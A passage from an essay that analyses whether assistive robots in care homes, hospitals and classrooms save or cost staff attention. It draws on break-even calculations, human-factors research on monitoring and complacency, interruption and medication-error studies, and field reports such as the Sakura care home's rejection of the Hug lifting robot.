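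Even with a robot that never failed, she would lose 20 minutes a shift if she watched it half the time. A robot that failed on every fifth delivery would save her 36 minutes a shift if she didn't watch it at all, but only if it reported its failures. Otherwise eight drinks a shift might never arrive, and the calculation would leave them out because it counts only her time.

Dividing by the 40 deliveries shows that the robot saves time when 6*w* + 8*p* is less than 2.5, where *w* is the share of running time she spends watching and *p* is the failure rate. At a 95% success rate, she can watch it for up to 35% of its running time before it takes more of her time than it saves. At an 80% success rate, the limit is 15%.

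Before overhead, the better robot saves 1.1 minutes per delivery, so it needs to make at least 19 deliveries a shift to cover the 20 minutes of overhead. The worse robot loses 1.6 minutes per delivery, so she loses more time the more she uses it.

Slowing the robot down can also reduce its attention demand while taking up more of the care worker's time. If the better robot took 12 minutes over each delivery and still failed on one in 20, it would run for 240 minutes between failures. Its attention demand, leaving out monitoring, would fall from 6% to 3%. But if the care worker still watched a quarter of the time, monitoring 40 deliveries would take 120 minutes, and the 24-minute saving would become a 36-minute loss.

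The result depends heavily on how much other work a minute of watching displaces. The table counts it as a full minute lost, which overstates the loss if she can see the corridor from the desk where she writes her notes. *Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) distinguishes checking a robot now and then from giving it a little attention continuously, and neither necessarily takes all of a person's attention. If each minute of watching takes half a minute from other work, the better robot saves 54 minutes and the worse one loses 24.

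### What the sums take for granted

The break-even condition and the models behind it assume that the supervisor knows when to look back at the robot, that switching to and from it takes no time or effort, and that she can use the time the robot saves her. All three assumptions are doubtful in care and teaching.

In Crandall and colleagues' study, the software handed the robot back to the operator when its neglect time was up. A care worker gets no such prompt unless the robot reports its own failures. Knowing the average time between failures doesn't help her much. If the 95% robot's failures are independent and she leaves it for 20 deliveries, its average between failures, there is a 64% chance that it will have failed before she gets back.

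Crandall and colleagues suggest that designers could instead choose a level of confidence, such as being 90% sure that the robot won't fail. At 90%, the teacher could leave the robot for two deliveries, or 12 minutes, instead of 120 minutes. She couldn't leave the 80% robot for even one delivery. In practice, how long she leaves a robot will depend on how much she trusts it, and people often watch a machine more or less than its failure rate warrants. A teacher with her back to the robot may also hear about a failure from the pupils.

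The models partly account for switching to the robot. Interaction effort includes finding out what is going on, and Crandall and colleagues show that performance keeps dropping while the operator catches up. But the models leave out the effort of returning to the interrupted task. Students can drop a game of Tetris without harm, but a care worker may have to leave someone half-dressed. Other residents also have to wait while she sees to the robot, much as vehicles wait when one remote driver is responsible for several. Nickerson and Skiena cite a test of remote driving in which the average intervention took 161 seconds. They calculate that if four vehicles needed help one after another, the last would go unwatched for over eight minutes.

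Saved time is easiest to use when workers have other work nearby that can start and stop at any time. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a factory worker did electrical checks on finished parts while a robot did the soldering. Care offers less work of this kind. The better drinks robot saves 24 minutes in total, but that is only 36 seconds per delivery, which is too short for a care worker to sit down with a resident.

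Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, argue that a completed delivery, released staff time and extra care are separate outcomes. They say extra care requires the right person to be free for long enough when there is something useful to do. They simulated two delivery robots in a hospital and measured how long transporters, the staff who carry items around, were idle in spells of at least ten minutes. For every 100 beds, this idle time fell by 11.5 minutes a day, while supporting the robots took 56.4 minutes a day.

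Their later simulation, *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026), replays 33,079 real transport requests from a hospital in Freiburg. It counts no time for watching the robots, and only 2% of missions have a fault, which takes 12 minutes on average to fix. Even so, the robots helped little. Where transporters did all the loading, receiving and cleaning, the main dispatch rule freed 4.7 minutes of their time a day, but the transporters lost as much time from their other duties as they did without robots. The rule tended to send robots when there was a queue, so when transporters supported them, 46% of missions began with no transporter free. The staffing and handling times in both simulations are assumptions, so the exact minutes matter less than the pattern. A classroom timetable has the same effect, since a teacher can't save ten minutes freed during silent reading for the maths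 lesson, when several pupils need her at once.

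## Why people keep watching, and why they stop too soon

In the break-even sums, the care worker lost more time to watching the better drinks robot than to rescuing it, but the amount of watching was an assumption. Psychologists have long studied how people supervise machines, mostly with pilots and plant operators. Their results test premise 3, that noticing failures takes attention even while the robot works. They also show that people can watch a machine too little as well as too much, a problem the sums leave out.

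### Looking as sampling

A care worker supervising a drinks robot for eight hours glances at it, goes back to a resident and glances again later, so she sees only a sample of what it does. How often she looks should depend on how likely the robot is to have failed, how much a missed failure would matter, and what else she has to do.

A model called SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value, puts these factors into an equation. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, added it to NASA software that simulates pilots. It gives the probability that a person will look at a particular area, such as a window or a dial:

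P = *s*·S − *ef*·EF + *ex*·EX + *v*·V

Salience (S) is how strongly something in an area catches the eye, and effort (EF) is how far the person has to turn to see it. Expectancy (EX) is how often things happen in that area, and value (V) is how much the area matters to the person's current tasks. The lowercase letters are weights.

The software calculates an area's value by multiplying each task's importance by the area's relevance to that task and adding the results. Suppose the care worker is helping a resident with a swallowing problem to drink. That task has an importance of 0.9, and the robot's round has an importance of 0.1. If the corridor has a relevance of 0.8 to the round and none to helping the resident, its value is 0.08. When she goes back to her notes, and they matter as much as the round, the corridor's value rises to 0.4.

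Expectancy is harder to apply to robots, because the model measures it by the rate of events, and most events aren't failures. A robot that keeps turning and beeping will attract looks even if it never gets stuck. In the engineer John Senders's experiments with dials, people looked at each dial almost in proportion to how fast its reading changed. Later experiments showed that people rely partly on peripheral vision to do this, and spread their attention badly without it. A care worker in a resident's bedroom has no peripheral view of the corridor.

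SEEV predicts where people look, and a simple inspection calculation gives a rough estimate of how often they should. Suppose each look takes *k* minutes of a care worker's time, the robot fails *f* times per minute of running, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed is as bad as losing *c* minutes of her time. If she looks every *T* minutes, she spends *k*/*T* minutes looking per minute of running. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average, so she also loses the equivalent of *f*·*c*·*T*/2 minutes per minute of running to unnoticed failures. The total is lowest when *T* = √(2*k*/*fc*).

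Suppose each look takes her a minute, because she has to walk to the door and back, and *c* is also one. The drinks robot still takes six minutes per delivery, and all its failures are silent.

| Success rate | Failures per shift | Best interval between looks | Running time spent looking | Average time until she notices a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 8 minutes | 13% | 4 minutes |
| 95% | 2 | 15 minutes | 6% | 8 minutes |
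| 99.5% | 1 every 5 shifts | 49 minutes | 2% | 24 minutes |

If a late drink mattered only a tenth as much, the intervals would be about three times as long. These shares are well below the quarter and the half assumed in the break-even table, so a disciplined supervisor could get a small net benefit from even the 80% robot. But few people check robots on a schedule. Olsen and Wood's volunteers watched robots that would have managed alone, and pilots with a faulty aid have done something similar.

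### Reliance and compliance

People rely on an alert when they take its silence to mean that all is well and get on with other work. They comply with it when it sounds and they stop that work to look. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that reliance and compliance are observable behaviours rather than feelings such as trust. A care worker can distrust the robot and still rely on it because she has no time to check.

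Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used eye tracking to measure both. In the study, 39 student pilots flew a simulated unmanned aircraft to a series of targets and reported what they saw there. On the way, they searched a camera image for small camouflaged objects and checked a set of gauges for system failures, which occurred ten times.

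One group of pilots had no help with the gauges, and another had an auditory alert that never made a mistake. The other two groups had alerts that Wickens and colleagues rate as 60% reliable. One of these gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew which kind of mistake their alert tended to make, but not how often.

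| | No alert | Perfect alert | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the gauges, in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Gaze on the camera image, in quiet periods | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The pilots whose alert missed failures relied on it less. They looked at the gauges longer than pilots with no alert did, mostly by spending less time on the camera image. But when they were busy, they still detected fewer failures than the pilots with no alert.

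False alarms mainly reduced compliance. When the alert sounded, these pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, nearly as long as pilots without an alert took to notice a failure. Wickens and colleagues calculate that the pilots with the alert then spent about another 7.5 seconds making sure it was real. In quiet periods, they looked at the gauges about as much as the pilots with no alert, so the alert didn't save them attention then either.

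The evidence for the delay is strong, but the evidence that misses drew attention away from the camera image is weaker, because each group had roughly ten pilots and the difference between the two faulty alerts narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Still, the pattern fits premise 3. A robot that fails silently is like the alert that misses failures, so its supervisor has to keep checking it while it works. Hobbit, which raised 555 emergency calls, none for a real emergency, is like the alert that gives false alarms. After a week or two of such calls, a relative might well take longer to go and look.

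Flying to the targets and reporting on them hardly suffered in any group, because the pilots protected their most important job. A care worker would probably also protect the task she considered most urgent, and supervise the robot at the expense of less urgent ones.

False alarms can do less harm than misses. In the experiments in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots kept a cursor on target while an alert warned them of approaching aircraft. When the alert was more prone to false alarms, they complied with it less but tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that some extra false alarms are justified, but they also note that people usually do check false alarms eventually, so false alarms add interruptions.

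People don't always comply more when a system is more reliable. In the driving experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low.

Rare failures make the problem worse, because most alerts will be false even if the detector is fairly good. Suppose a detector on the drinks robot catches 90% of failures and wrongly reports a failure on 10% of good deliveries. On the 80% robot it would raise about ten alerts a shift, of which three would be false. On the 95% robot it would raise between five and six, of which about two-thirds would be false, so each alert would be less worth responding to.

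### How unreliable is too unreliable?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 data points from 20 studies and found that people tended to do worse with a diagnostic aid than without it when the aid was less than about 70% reliable. The 2005 flight study, citing an earlier version of the work, also gives roughly 70%. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75%, and add that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even though they would do better to ignore it.

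A success rate of 70% may not be the right cutoff for a care home choosing a robot, because the figure comes from studies of diagnostic aids. An aid answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a gauge is faulty, and could get half of such questions right by tossing a coin if both answers were equally common. A robot that delivers 50% of its drinks, however, has done 20 real deliveries. When an aid is wrong, the person can look at the gauge and decide for herself, but a robot that fails may already have spilled the tea. The studies also compare people using an aid with people doing the same monitoring alone, whereas the drinks robot replaces carrying with monitoring.

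Under the break-even condition, the drinks robot starts to save the care worker time at a success rate of 69% if she never watches it. The closeness of this figure to the threshold in Wickens and Dixon is a coincidence. The break-even rate rises to about 88% if she watches a quarter of the time, or if she never watches but each failure takes 20 minutes to put right instead of eight. Each home would therefore have to work out its own figure, and a robot with a success rate in the seventies could save time in one home but lose it in another.

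### Watching a machine that seldom fails

A high success rate brings its own difficulty, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described for chemical plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do the parts the designers couldn't automate, including checking that the automation works. She called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible". At one plant, managers had to be there at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

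Bainbridge's case rests partly on research into vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention for something rare. Experiments from around 1950 on showed that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a source for more than about half an hour if very little happens there. Asking the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

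The operator also gets worse at taking over. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may perform like a beginner when something goes wrong. This matters less for a drinks robot than for a chemical plant, since a care worker doesn't forget how to carry a cup. But she may well forget how to restart the robot or which button releases its wheels, and the less often the robot fails, the less practice she gets.

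Watching is also hard work. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking photographs of objects it had found. Each person did three ten-minute sessions and rated the workload after each one on a standard questionnaire. The average rating was 51.5 with no alerts, 43.8 when the robot raised alerts based on fixed rules, such as when it had not moved for 12 seconds, and 39.5 when the alerts came from a system that had learned from earlier missions when help was likely to be useful. Participants said the alerts spared them some of the constant checking. The sessions were too short for boredom to explain the difference, so the strain probably came from doing two things at once.

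Carers rarely watch anything continuously for half an hour, so the vigilance experiments may not apply well to a care worker who looks up from a resident every ten minutes. Complacency seems the more likely problem. It means checking automation less than its failure rate warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes complacency from the tiredness that comes with time on watch, and attributes it to people overestimating a system's competence.

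*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Forty people did four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel themselves while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants the system's reliability stayed high or stayed low, while for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

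After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than people whose system's reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people caught malfunctions very efficiently at any level of reliability. Complacency therefore came from having other work to do, as people in a care home or classroom normally do. The experiment gives less clear evidence on how reliable a system must be before people stop checking it, because the constant group included both reliability levels. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which reviews later work, concludes that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and that it affects experts as well as novices.

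Some researchers doubt that poor monitoring is always complacency. To show that people check too seldom, we need to know how often they should check. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best way to divide attention in a similar flight simulation and compares it with what people did. People using automation whose reliability was high and constant monitored less efficiently than they could have, but their monitoring improved over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse.

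Likewise, in the inspection table, a care worker who checks the 99.5% robot at the best possible interval still takes 24 minutes on average to notice a silent failure. Checking more often would waste more time than it saved, because the robot fails only once every five shifts. The delay is therefore not complacent, though her manager might see it that way.

### A poor robot and a nearly reliable one

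Put together, these findings create a dilemma for anyone who wants a robot to free up carers' attention:

1. A robot that often fails silently needs frequent looks, and it loses the benefit of the doubt between them.
2. As the robot improves, failures become rarer, so most looks find nothing wrong.
3. People respond by looking less. They are right to do so up to a point, but with other work at hand they may go beyond it.
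4. Each remaining failure then lasts longer before anyone notices, and the person who finds it has had less practice at dealing with it.
5. Rarer failures aren't necessarily milder. A robot that gives one resident's drink to another once a month is more dangerous than one that gets stuck every day.

So a poor robot takes up attention, and people are bad at sustaining the kind of attention that a nearly reliable one needs. More reliable robots are still better. In the table, failures go unnoticed for a total of about 31 minutes a shift on the 80% robot and about five on the 99.5% robot. But if one rare, silent failure could seriously hurt someone, the extra reliability brings less relief than you would expect from the failure count, because *c* is large and the care worker should keep looking often at a robot that is almost always fine.

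Premise 3 therefore holds for robots with silent failures, whatever their success rate, unless the failures don't matter. It also holds, more weakly, for robots that report failures, because carers have to trust that the reports are accurate and that no report means no failure. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously" rather than degrade gradually. By that standard, a drinks robot that stops in the middle of the corridor is better than one that keeps delivering half-full cups.

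### What weakens the dilemma

Often the stakes are low. If the robot is bringing biscuits, the care worker can leave it for an hour and accept that occasionally somebody will get theirs late. A resident may also notice a failure before the care worker does and ask where their tea is, although a resident with advanced dementia may not be able to.

Knowing how a robot tends to fail helps too. A care worker who knows that it gets stuck only at the lift can check it there and ignore it elsewhere. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people do puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times. For some people it failed the same way each time, for example by freezing for 15 seconds while holding a piece, and for others it failed in three different ways. People's trust in the robot fell less when the failures were all of one kind. The study measured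 trust rather than attention, and three failures in one session are too few to learn a pattern from, but the result suggests that a predictable fault is easier to tolerate. The paper also mentions professional dancers who came to trust an erratic robot as they learned to anticipate its movements.

Training is the usual answer, and Bainbridge recommended regular practice on a simulator or with the real controls. She also noted that the most successful automatic systems may need the most training, because their operators get little practice on the job. It is hard to convince a care home manager of this when they have just bought a robot because it rarely fails.

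*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* compared novices with experienced operators, which gives some idea of what training could achieve. In the study, 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four sets of tunnels and could step in once in each by marking a place for it to go. They all saw the same recorded run until they stepped in, so any difference in timing came from the participants. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much more ground the robot covered.

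The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other operators, and the robot covered no more ground with their help than it would have alone. It covered significantly more with help from the five experienced operators and the 11 people in between. In one of the four scenarios, the robot did better without any help. Confidence did not reflect skill, as the novices rated theirs at 7.0 out of 10, the experienced operators at 6.8 and the middle group at only 4.2.

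A new care worker may make the same mistake. If she goes out to the drinks robot each time it pauses for a walker, she wastes her time, because it would have moved off by itself. Knowing which pauses to ignore is probably the most valuable thing she could learn. The study was small, though, with only five experts, and its robot was in a tunnel. The participants also had nothing else to do, so the study measured how well they judged the robot but not how often they would have checked on it while caring for a resident. Most of them, particularly the novices, said they would rather the robot asked for help.

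A machine could also do the watching, since software doesn't get bored. *Body and Soul* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model, Astra, supervised a separate model that controlled a robot. The robot had failed 85 scenes on its own. With Astra supervising, it completed 37 of them but failed 11 that it had completed alone. Astra had intervened in all 11. In one scene, which may have been a false alarm, it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn. Astra also intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that the robot failed both times. So it usually acted when something was wrong, but the rescue then failed, for example because the robot missed a second grasp. In a care home, a supervisor like that might save the care worker some trips to the door, but she would still have to go out and free the robot.

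## What attention to the robot costs the person served

The break-even sums counted only the minutes the care worker spent on the robot. Premise 4, that attention to the robot comes at the expense of the person served, also covers attention lost while she is still with that person. Suppose she is helping a resident with a swallowing problem to drink when the robot stops in the corridor. If she goes out to free it, he loses eight minutes of her time. If she stays but keeps listening for the robot's wheels, she may not notice that he is holding water in his mouth. Similarly, a teacher can stand next to a confused pupil while looking over his head at a stalled robot.

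A shift record would show the time lost but wouldn't capture the loss of attention. Most of the evidence on lost attention comes from studies of interruptions, which measure how quickly and accurately people work after being interrupted.

### Picking up where you left off

*Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* distinguishes distractions, such as a loud conversation, which people only have to ignore, from interruptions, which give them a second task and require them to remember to return to the first. It reports that people often forget to return. A drinks robot humming past the door only distracts a care worker, but it interrupts her if it calls for help, and she interrupts herself if she stops what she is doing to check on it.

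The resumption lag is the time people need to get going again after an interruption. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, measured it while students programmed a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds, the screen switched to a game of following a moving aeroplane with the mouse. Students took about 1.5 seconds to make their next click after an interruption, against 0.9 seconds between clicks when nothing interrupted them. The lag grew with the length of the interruption, then began to level off for interruptions of around 15 to 25 seconds. Monk and colleagues suggest this is because the memory of what you were about to do fades quickly at first and then more slowly. The timing of an interruption can matter too. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, a 2025 experiment, interruptions delayed people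 by 639 milliseconds before the third step of a task and 485 before the second, and their length made no difference.

At 0.6 seconds each, a hundred glances at the robot would take up one minute of the care worker's shift. But the students returned to a video recorder that was as they had left it, whereas a half-dressed resident may have got cold or upset, or taken his other arm out of the sleeve, so the delay in resuming care is probably much longer.

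The errors are more worrying than the delay. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), 300 students repeatedly did a seven-step task in a fixed order. Each step asked a different question about the characters on the screen, such as whether one was red or yellow. About every six steps, the students were interrupted and had to type a few characters. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds raised the rate at which they went to the wrong step from 1.8% to 5.8%, and interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds raised it from 2.0% to 4.3%. The students still answered the questions as accurately as before and hardly slowed down, so many probably didn't realise that they had lost their place. After the longer interruptions, their most common mistake was to repeat the step they had just done.

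A look at the robot can easily take 2.8 seconds. A care worker who loses her place while thickening a drink could add the powder twice. But looking may disrupt people less than typing does, and she can often tell from the cup how far she has got.

### Interrupted nurses and medication errors

Giving out medicines also depends on doing several steps correctly and in order. In Westbrook and colleagues' *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (2010), observers followed 98 nurses on six wards of two Sydney teaching hospitals for 505 hours as they prepared and gave 4,271 medicines to 720 patients. The observers recorded interruptions and procedural failures, such as lapses in sterile technique. The researchers then compared what the nurses had given with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

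Nurses were interrupted in 53% of medication administrations. With each interruption, procedural failures were 12.1% more common and clinical errors 12.7% more common. Nurses made at least one clinical error in 25.3% of administrations with no interruptions and in 38.9% of those with three. The estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3% with no interruptions to 4.7% with four. Experienced nurses were no less likely to make clinical errors.

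A single interruption looks less dangerous in the study's totals. Of the 2,266 administrations with at least one interruption, 560 (24.7%) had a clinical error, slightly less than the rate with none. The rise in the raw clinical error figures comes from the few administrations with several interruptions, and only about 175 had three. Procedural failures, however, rose overall, from 69.6% without interruptions to 78.6% with at least one.

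Westbrook and colleagues only observed the nurses, so their study can't show that the interruptions caused the errors. A deteriorating patient or a chaotic shift could produce both. Complicated medicines also take longer to give, which leaves more time for someone to interrupt. The association did not depend on the hospital or the kind of nurse, but differences between patients or shifts could still explain it.

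*Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* (Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in a mock chemotherapy unit in Toronto, with actors as patients, relatives and colleagues. The same 18 nurses worked there with and without interruptions, and significantly more of them made errors when interrupted. When interrupted, 16 of the 18 failed to notice that a syringe was 5 ml short, and 16 injected a drug too quickly or too slowly. In a second group, which was also interrupted but had visible timers, only six of 19 got the speed wrong. So interruptions can cause errors, at least when they are as frequent as they were here, with up to four during a single check.

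Results from real wards are less clear. Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, ran a randomised trial in 29 units of four French hospitals. In about half the units, nurses wore a vest asking people not to interrupt. These nurses made errors on 7.1% of opportunities, against 6.2% in the other units, a difference that could easily be chance. The vests didn't significantly reduce interruptions either, so the trial couldn't test whether fewer interruptions mean fewer errors. The researchers also looked for a link between interruptions and errors, as Westbrook and colleagues had done, and found none. But they had planned the trial to detect a 45% fall in errors, so it could have missed an effect of 12%.

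Few other trials settle the question. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Evidence Briefings on Interventions* (2021) mentions only two randomised trials, one of which found no change in interruptions or errors. *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue* (Westbrook, Raban and colleagues, 2018), an observational study that shadowed 36 doctors for 120 hours, again found an association, this time between interruptions and prescribing errors. However, the 2026 review *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* found only one study linking interruptions to higher error rates, though several linked them to delays and heavier mental workload. The three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* also did not demonstrate an effect.

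Interruptions probably cause errors in tasks where people have to keep their place or remember a number, but a single interruption on an ordinary ward probably adds only a little risk. A care worker who checks on a robot while measuring medicine therefore takes a bigger risk than one who checks on it while chatting.

### How much a robot adds

The robot's calls would add to the interruptions staff already face. *Perceived Nursing Interruptions During Medication Administration* cites 270 hours of observation in a Chinese hospital, where nurses handling medicines were interrupted 12.7 times an hour. The interruptions lasted about 28 seconds each and took up just under 10% of the nurses' time. The 80% drinks robot fails only about once an hour, but at eight minutes a rescue, it would take up more time than all the other interruptions combined.

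The person served can also lose more time than the interruption takes. Patient Safety Learning's *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion* summarises a study of emergency doctors, who tended to spend less time on interrupted tasks and delayed or never resumed a significant share of them. Nurses seem better at returning. Johnson, Sanchez and colleagues found in *The impact of interruptions on medication errors in hospitals* that nurses went back to the medicines 97% of the time, after two and a half minutes on average, though one absence lasted 29 minutes. The study provides little evidence about errors, because only one of the 56 medication events it observed was uninterrupted, which left almost no basis for comparison.

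### What people stop noticing

The things a carer fails to notice are harder to count. In *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, people searched lung scans for nodules. Interruptions slowed them down because they lost track of where they had already looked, but did not make them miss more nodules. They could make up for an interruption by taking longer, since the scan stayed on the screen. A resident's wince is over in a second or two, and a care worker who was looking at the corridor can't go back and search for it.

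Teachers miss things even without a robot to look after. *Teachers' gaze over space and time in a real-world classroom*, an eye-tracking study of lessons by Smidekova, Janik and colleagues (2018), found that teachers looked at the most-watched pupils three to eight times as often as the least-watched. *Guiding attention in the classroom*, a 2025 eye-tracking study, reports that teachers differ in how well they monitor several pupils at once and in how much attention they give to struggling pupils.

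Neither study gave teachers a robot to watch as well as their pupils. If they had one, the pupils they already look at least often would probably lose the most. Suppose a teacher looks at one pupil every 30 seconds and another every four minutes. If a robot takes a fifth of her looks, and every pupil loses the same share, the first pupil's wait grows by 7.5 seconds, to 37.5 seconds, and the second's grows by a minute, to five minutes. If the second pupil has misunderstood the instructions, he will spend longer doing the exercise wrong.

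The real split could be worse than this. In Wickens and colleagues' flight study, pilots protected their most important task and let less urgent ones suffer. A teacher might likewise protect the group in front of her and take all of the robot's share of her attention from the quiet pupils at the back. A care worker has a similar choice between a resident who is calling and one who never calls.

### When the carer and the resident share the robot

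The strongest objection to premise 4 is that a robot doesn't always take the carer's attention away from the person served. A care worker who sits down with a resident and PARO, the robotic seal, may stroke it with him and ask about the pets he used to have, so that attending to the robot is part of caring for him.

The scoping review *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities* covers 69 studies, 60 of them about social robots. The few that compared sessions with more and less staff involvement had mixed results. Three found that the robot worked better when staff mediated, including one of PARO in a nursing home. Two found better results with less mediation, including one that brought residents together with preschool children. Perhaps the residents and children needed less help to start talking.

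I wouldn't read much into a three-to-two split, because the robots and activities differed, and 42 of the 64 studies in the review that reported a sample size had 25 participants or fewer. Still, the three studies are enough to show that staff attention to a robot can benefit residents. If it always came at their expense, sessions with more of it should have gone worse.

It is less clear how much the robot contributes. Only one study in the review compared a robot-led activity with an equivalent one led by a person, and the sessions led by occupational therapists had significantly greater therapeutic effects. Most of the others compared the robot with usual care or had no comparison group, so the benefits may have come from the extra attention residents got from being in a study. PARO may help partly by giving busy care workers a reason to sit down with residents.

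Sharing the robot can also burden the resident. In two of the studies, older people felt that the robot depended on them, and they didn't want the responsibility.

### Guiding an activity or repairing the robot

The sessions with PARO and the rescue in the corridor both count as time spent on a robot, but with PARO the carer is guiding an activity, while in the corridor she is dealing with a robot's failure. One way to tell them apart is whether she would still have the work if the robot did its job perfectly. She would still want to sit with the resident and the seal, but she would never have to push the drinks robot away from a chair.

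One robot in the review didn't speak the residents' language, so staff had to translate. The test above counts this as repair, because a robot that spoke the language would have made it unnecessary. But a care worker who translates is talking to the resident, watching his face and waiting for his answer, so he may well get more of her attention than he would have without the robot.

The test conflates two questions: why the robot needs the carer, and where her attention goes while she helps it. Premise 4 depends on the second. The premise is false for the resident in the conversation, because translating keeps her attention on him. The first question still matters for the home, because her other five residents have to wait while she translates, and this was one of two studies in which staff found operating the robot a burden that added to their work.

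Another robot in the review helped residents take their medicines but couldn't offer them a glass of water, so a caregiver had to be there. The robot failed every time if its task was to get the pill swallowed, but not if it was only to hand over the right one. Because the caregiver was there with the water, she could see whether the resident swallowed, which she couldn't have done from down the corridor. The robot didn't take her attention away from the resident, but it can't have saved her much time.

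## Care homes and hospitals: whether robots save work or add it

Few studies have followed assistive robots in working care homes and hospitals for long enough to show whether they save staff time. In the review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, which covers publications up to January 2022, only 16% of the systems were in practical use, and the rest were still in development or testing. The existing field studies seem to disagree. Researchers who watched or interviewed staff tend to report extra work, while economists who compared Japanese nursing homes found that homes with robots had more staff and less trouble keeping them.

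### A lifting robot that staff rejected

Wright spent seven months at a Japanese care home he calls Sakura, where 37 care staff looked after 80 residents. The residents' average age was 89, more than half used wheelchairs, and almost all had some dementia or a serious physical disability. The home was trying out Hug, a robot that lifts people; PARO, a robotic seal; and Pepper, a humanoid robot meant for conversation and entertainment.

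Hug looked the most likely to succeed, because over 80% of the care workers had back pain and they still lifted residents by hand. But Wright told the anthropologist Jason Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that staff rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than either of the others. They wanted to care for residents with their own hands, and one felt that the machine moved residents around "like a piece of luggage". Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, a review of Wright's book, notes that staff also had to move the robot to the resident before it could move the resident. The robot was also too big for some rooms and corridors, so it held up everyone else.

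A lifting robot can add work even if it never fails. Suppose two care workers take two minutes to lift a resident by hand. With the robot, one care worker can do the lift in two minutes, but needs another three to fetch the machine and put it back. The lift by hand uses four minutes of staff time and the robot lift uses five, so over 20 lifts a shift the home loses 20 minutes of staff time. The robot may well be worth using to protect staff from back injuries, but it doesn't free anyone to sit with a resident.

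Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright, who reports that besides cleaning, storing and updating the robots, staff had to explain them to residents repeatedly and monitor them constantly during use. The constant monitoring supports premise 3, that noticing failures takes attention even while the robot works. Wright concludes that the robots gave carers more tasks, took some of the skill out of their work and raised the home's costs. The home eventually stopped using the robots.

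This is good evidence, because he was there for months and saw the home before the robots arrived. But Sakura is one home, and most of the evidence about the robots comes from the staff's perspective. Hundt criticises the book for this focus on staff, citing Ito, a resident with dementia who grew so fond of PARO that she wanted to eat with it and take it to her room. Some care workers thought the seal was good for her, while others worried that she was withdrawing from people. Hundt suggests that time alone with PARO may have been a relief to her that staff didn't recognise. If so, a list of the extra work would leave out this benefit.

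Sakura probably wasn't unusual. At several other Japanese homes that had bought robots, Wright found substantial evidence that staff and residents had largely stopped using them within a few months. He also cites Danish care staff who rejected Telenoid, a remotely operated social robot, because it took extra time.

Sakura's staff accepted some machines. They kept their care records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners. Wright told Danely that staff accepted the vacuum cleaners because they did a job the care workers didn't want. The vacuum cleaners also need very little supervision, since one that gets stuck under a bed for two hours harms nobody.

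### Pepper for an hour a day

Pepper had more success in a care home that had the robot for three months, as described in *Care Workers Making Use of Robots* (Carros, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2022). Staff used it for 1 hour 7 minutes a day, mostly with one resident at a time. It did little to reduce their workload, but Carros and colleagues saw other benefits and think it could improve the quality of care.

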